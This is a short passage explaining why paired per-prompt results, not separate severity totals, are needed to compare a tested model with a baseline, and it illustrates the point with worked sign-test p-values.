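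Separate severity totals for each model can't replace the table either, because they don't show which prompts caused the failures. In the table, 2 prompts drew severe answers from both models, 11 from only the tested model, and 5 from only the baseline. A sign test on the 11 to 5 split gives a p-value of 0.21, so the difference could easily be chance. Now suppose the totals were the same, but the tested model had also failed severely on all 7 prompts where the baseline did. The split would then be 6 to 0, and the p-value 0.03.
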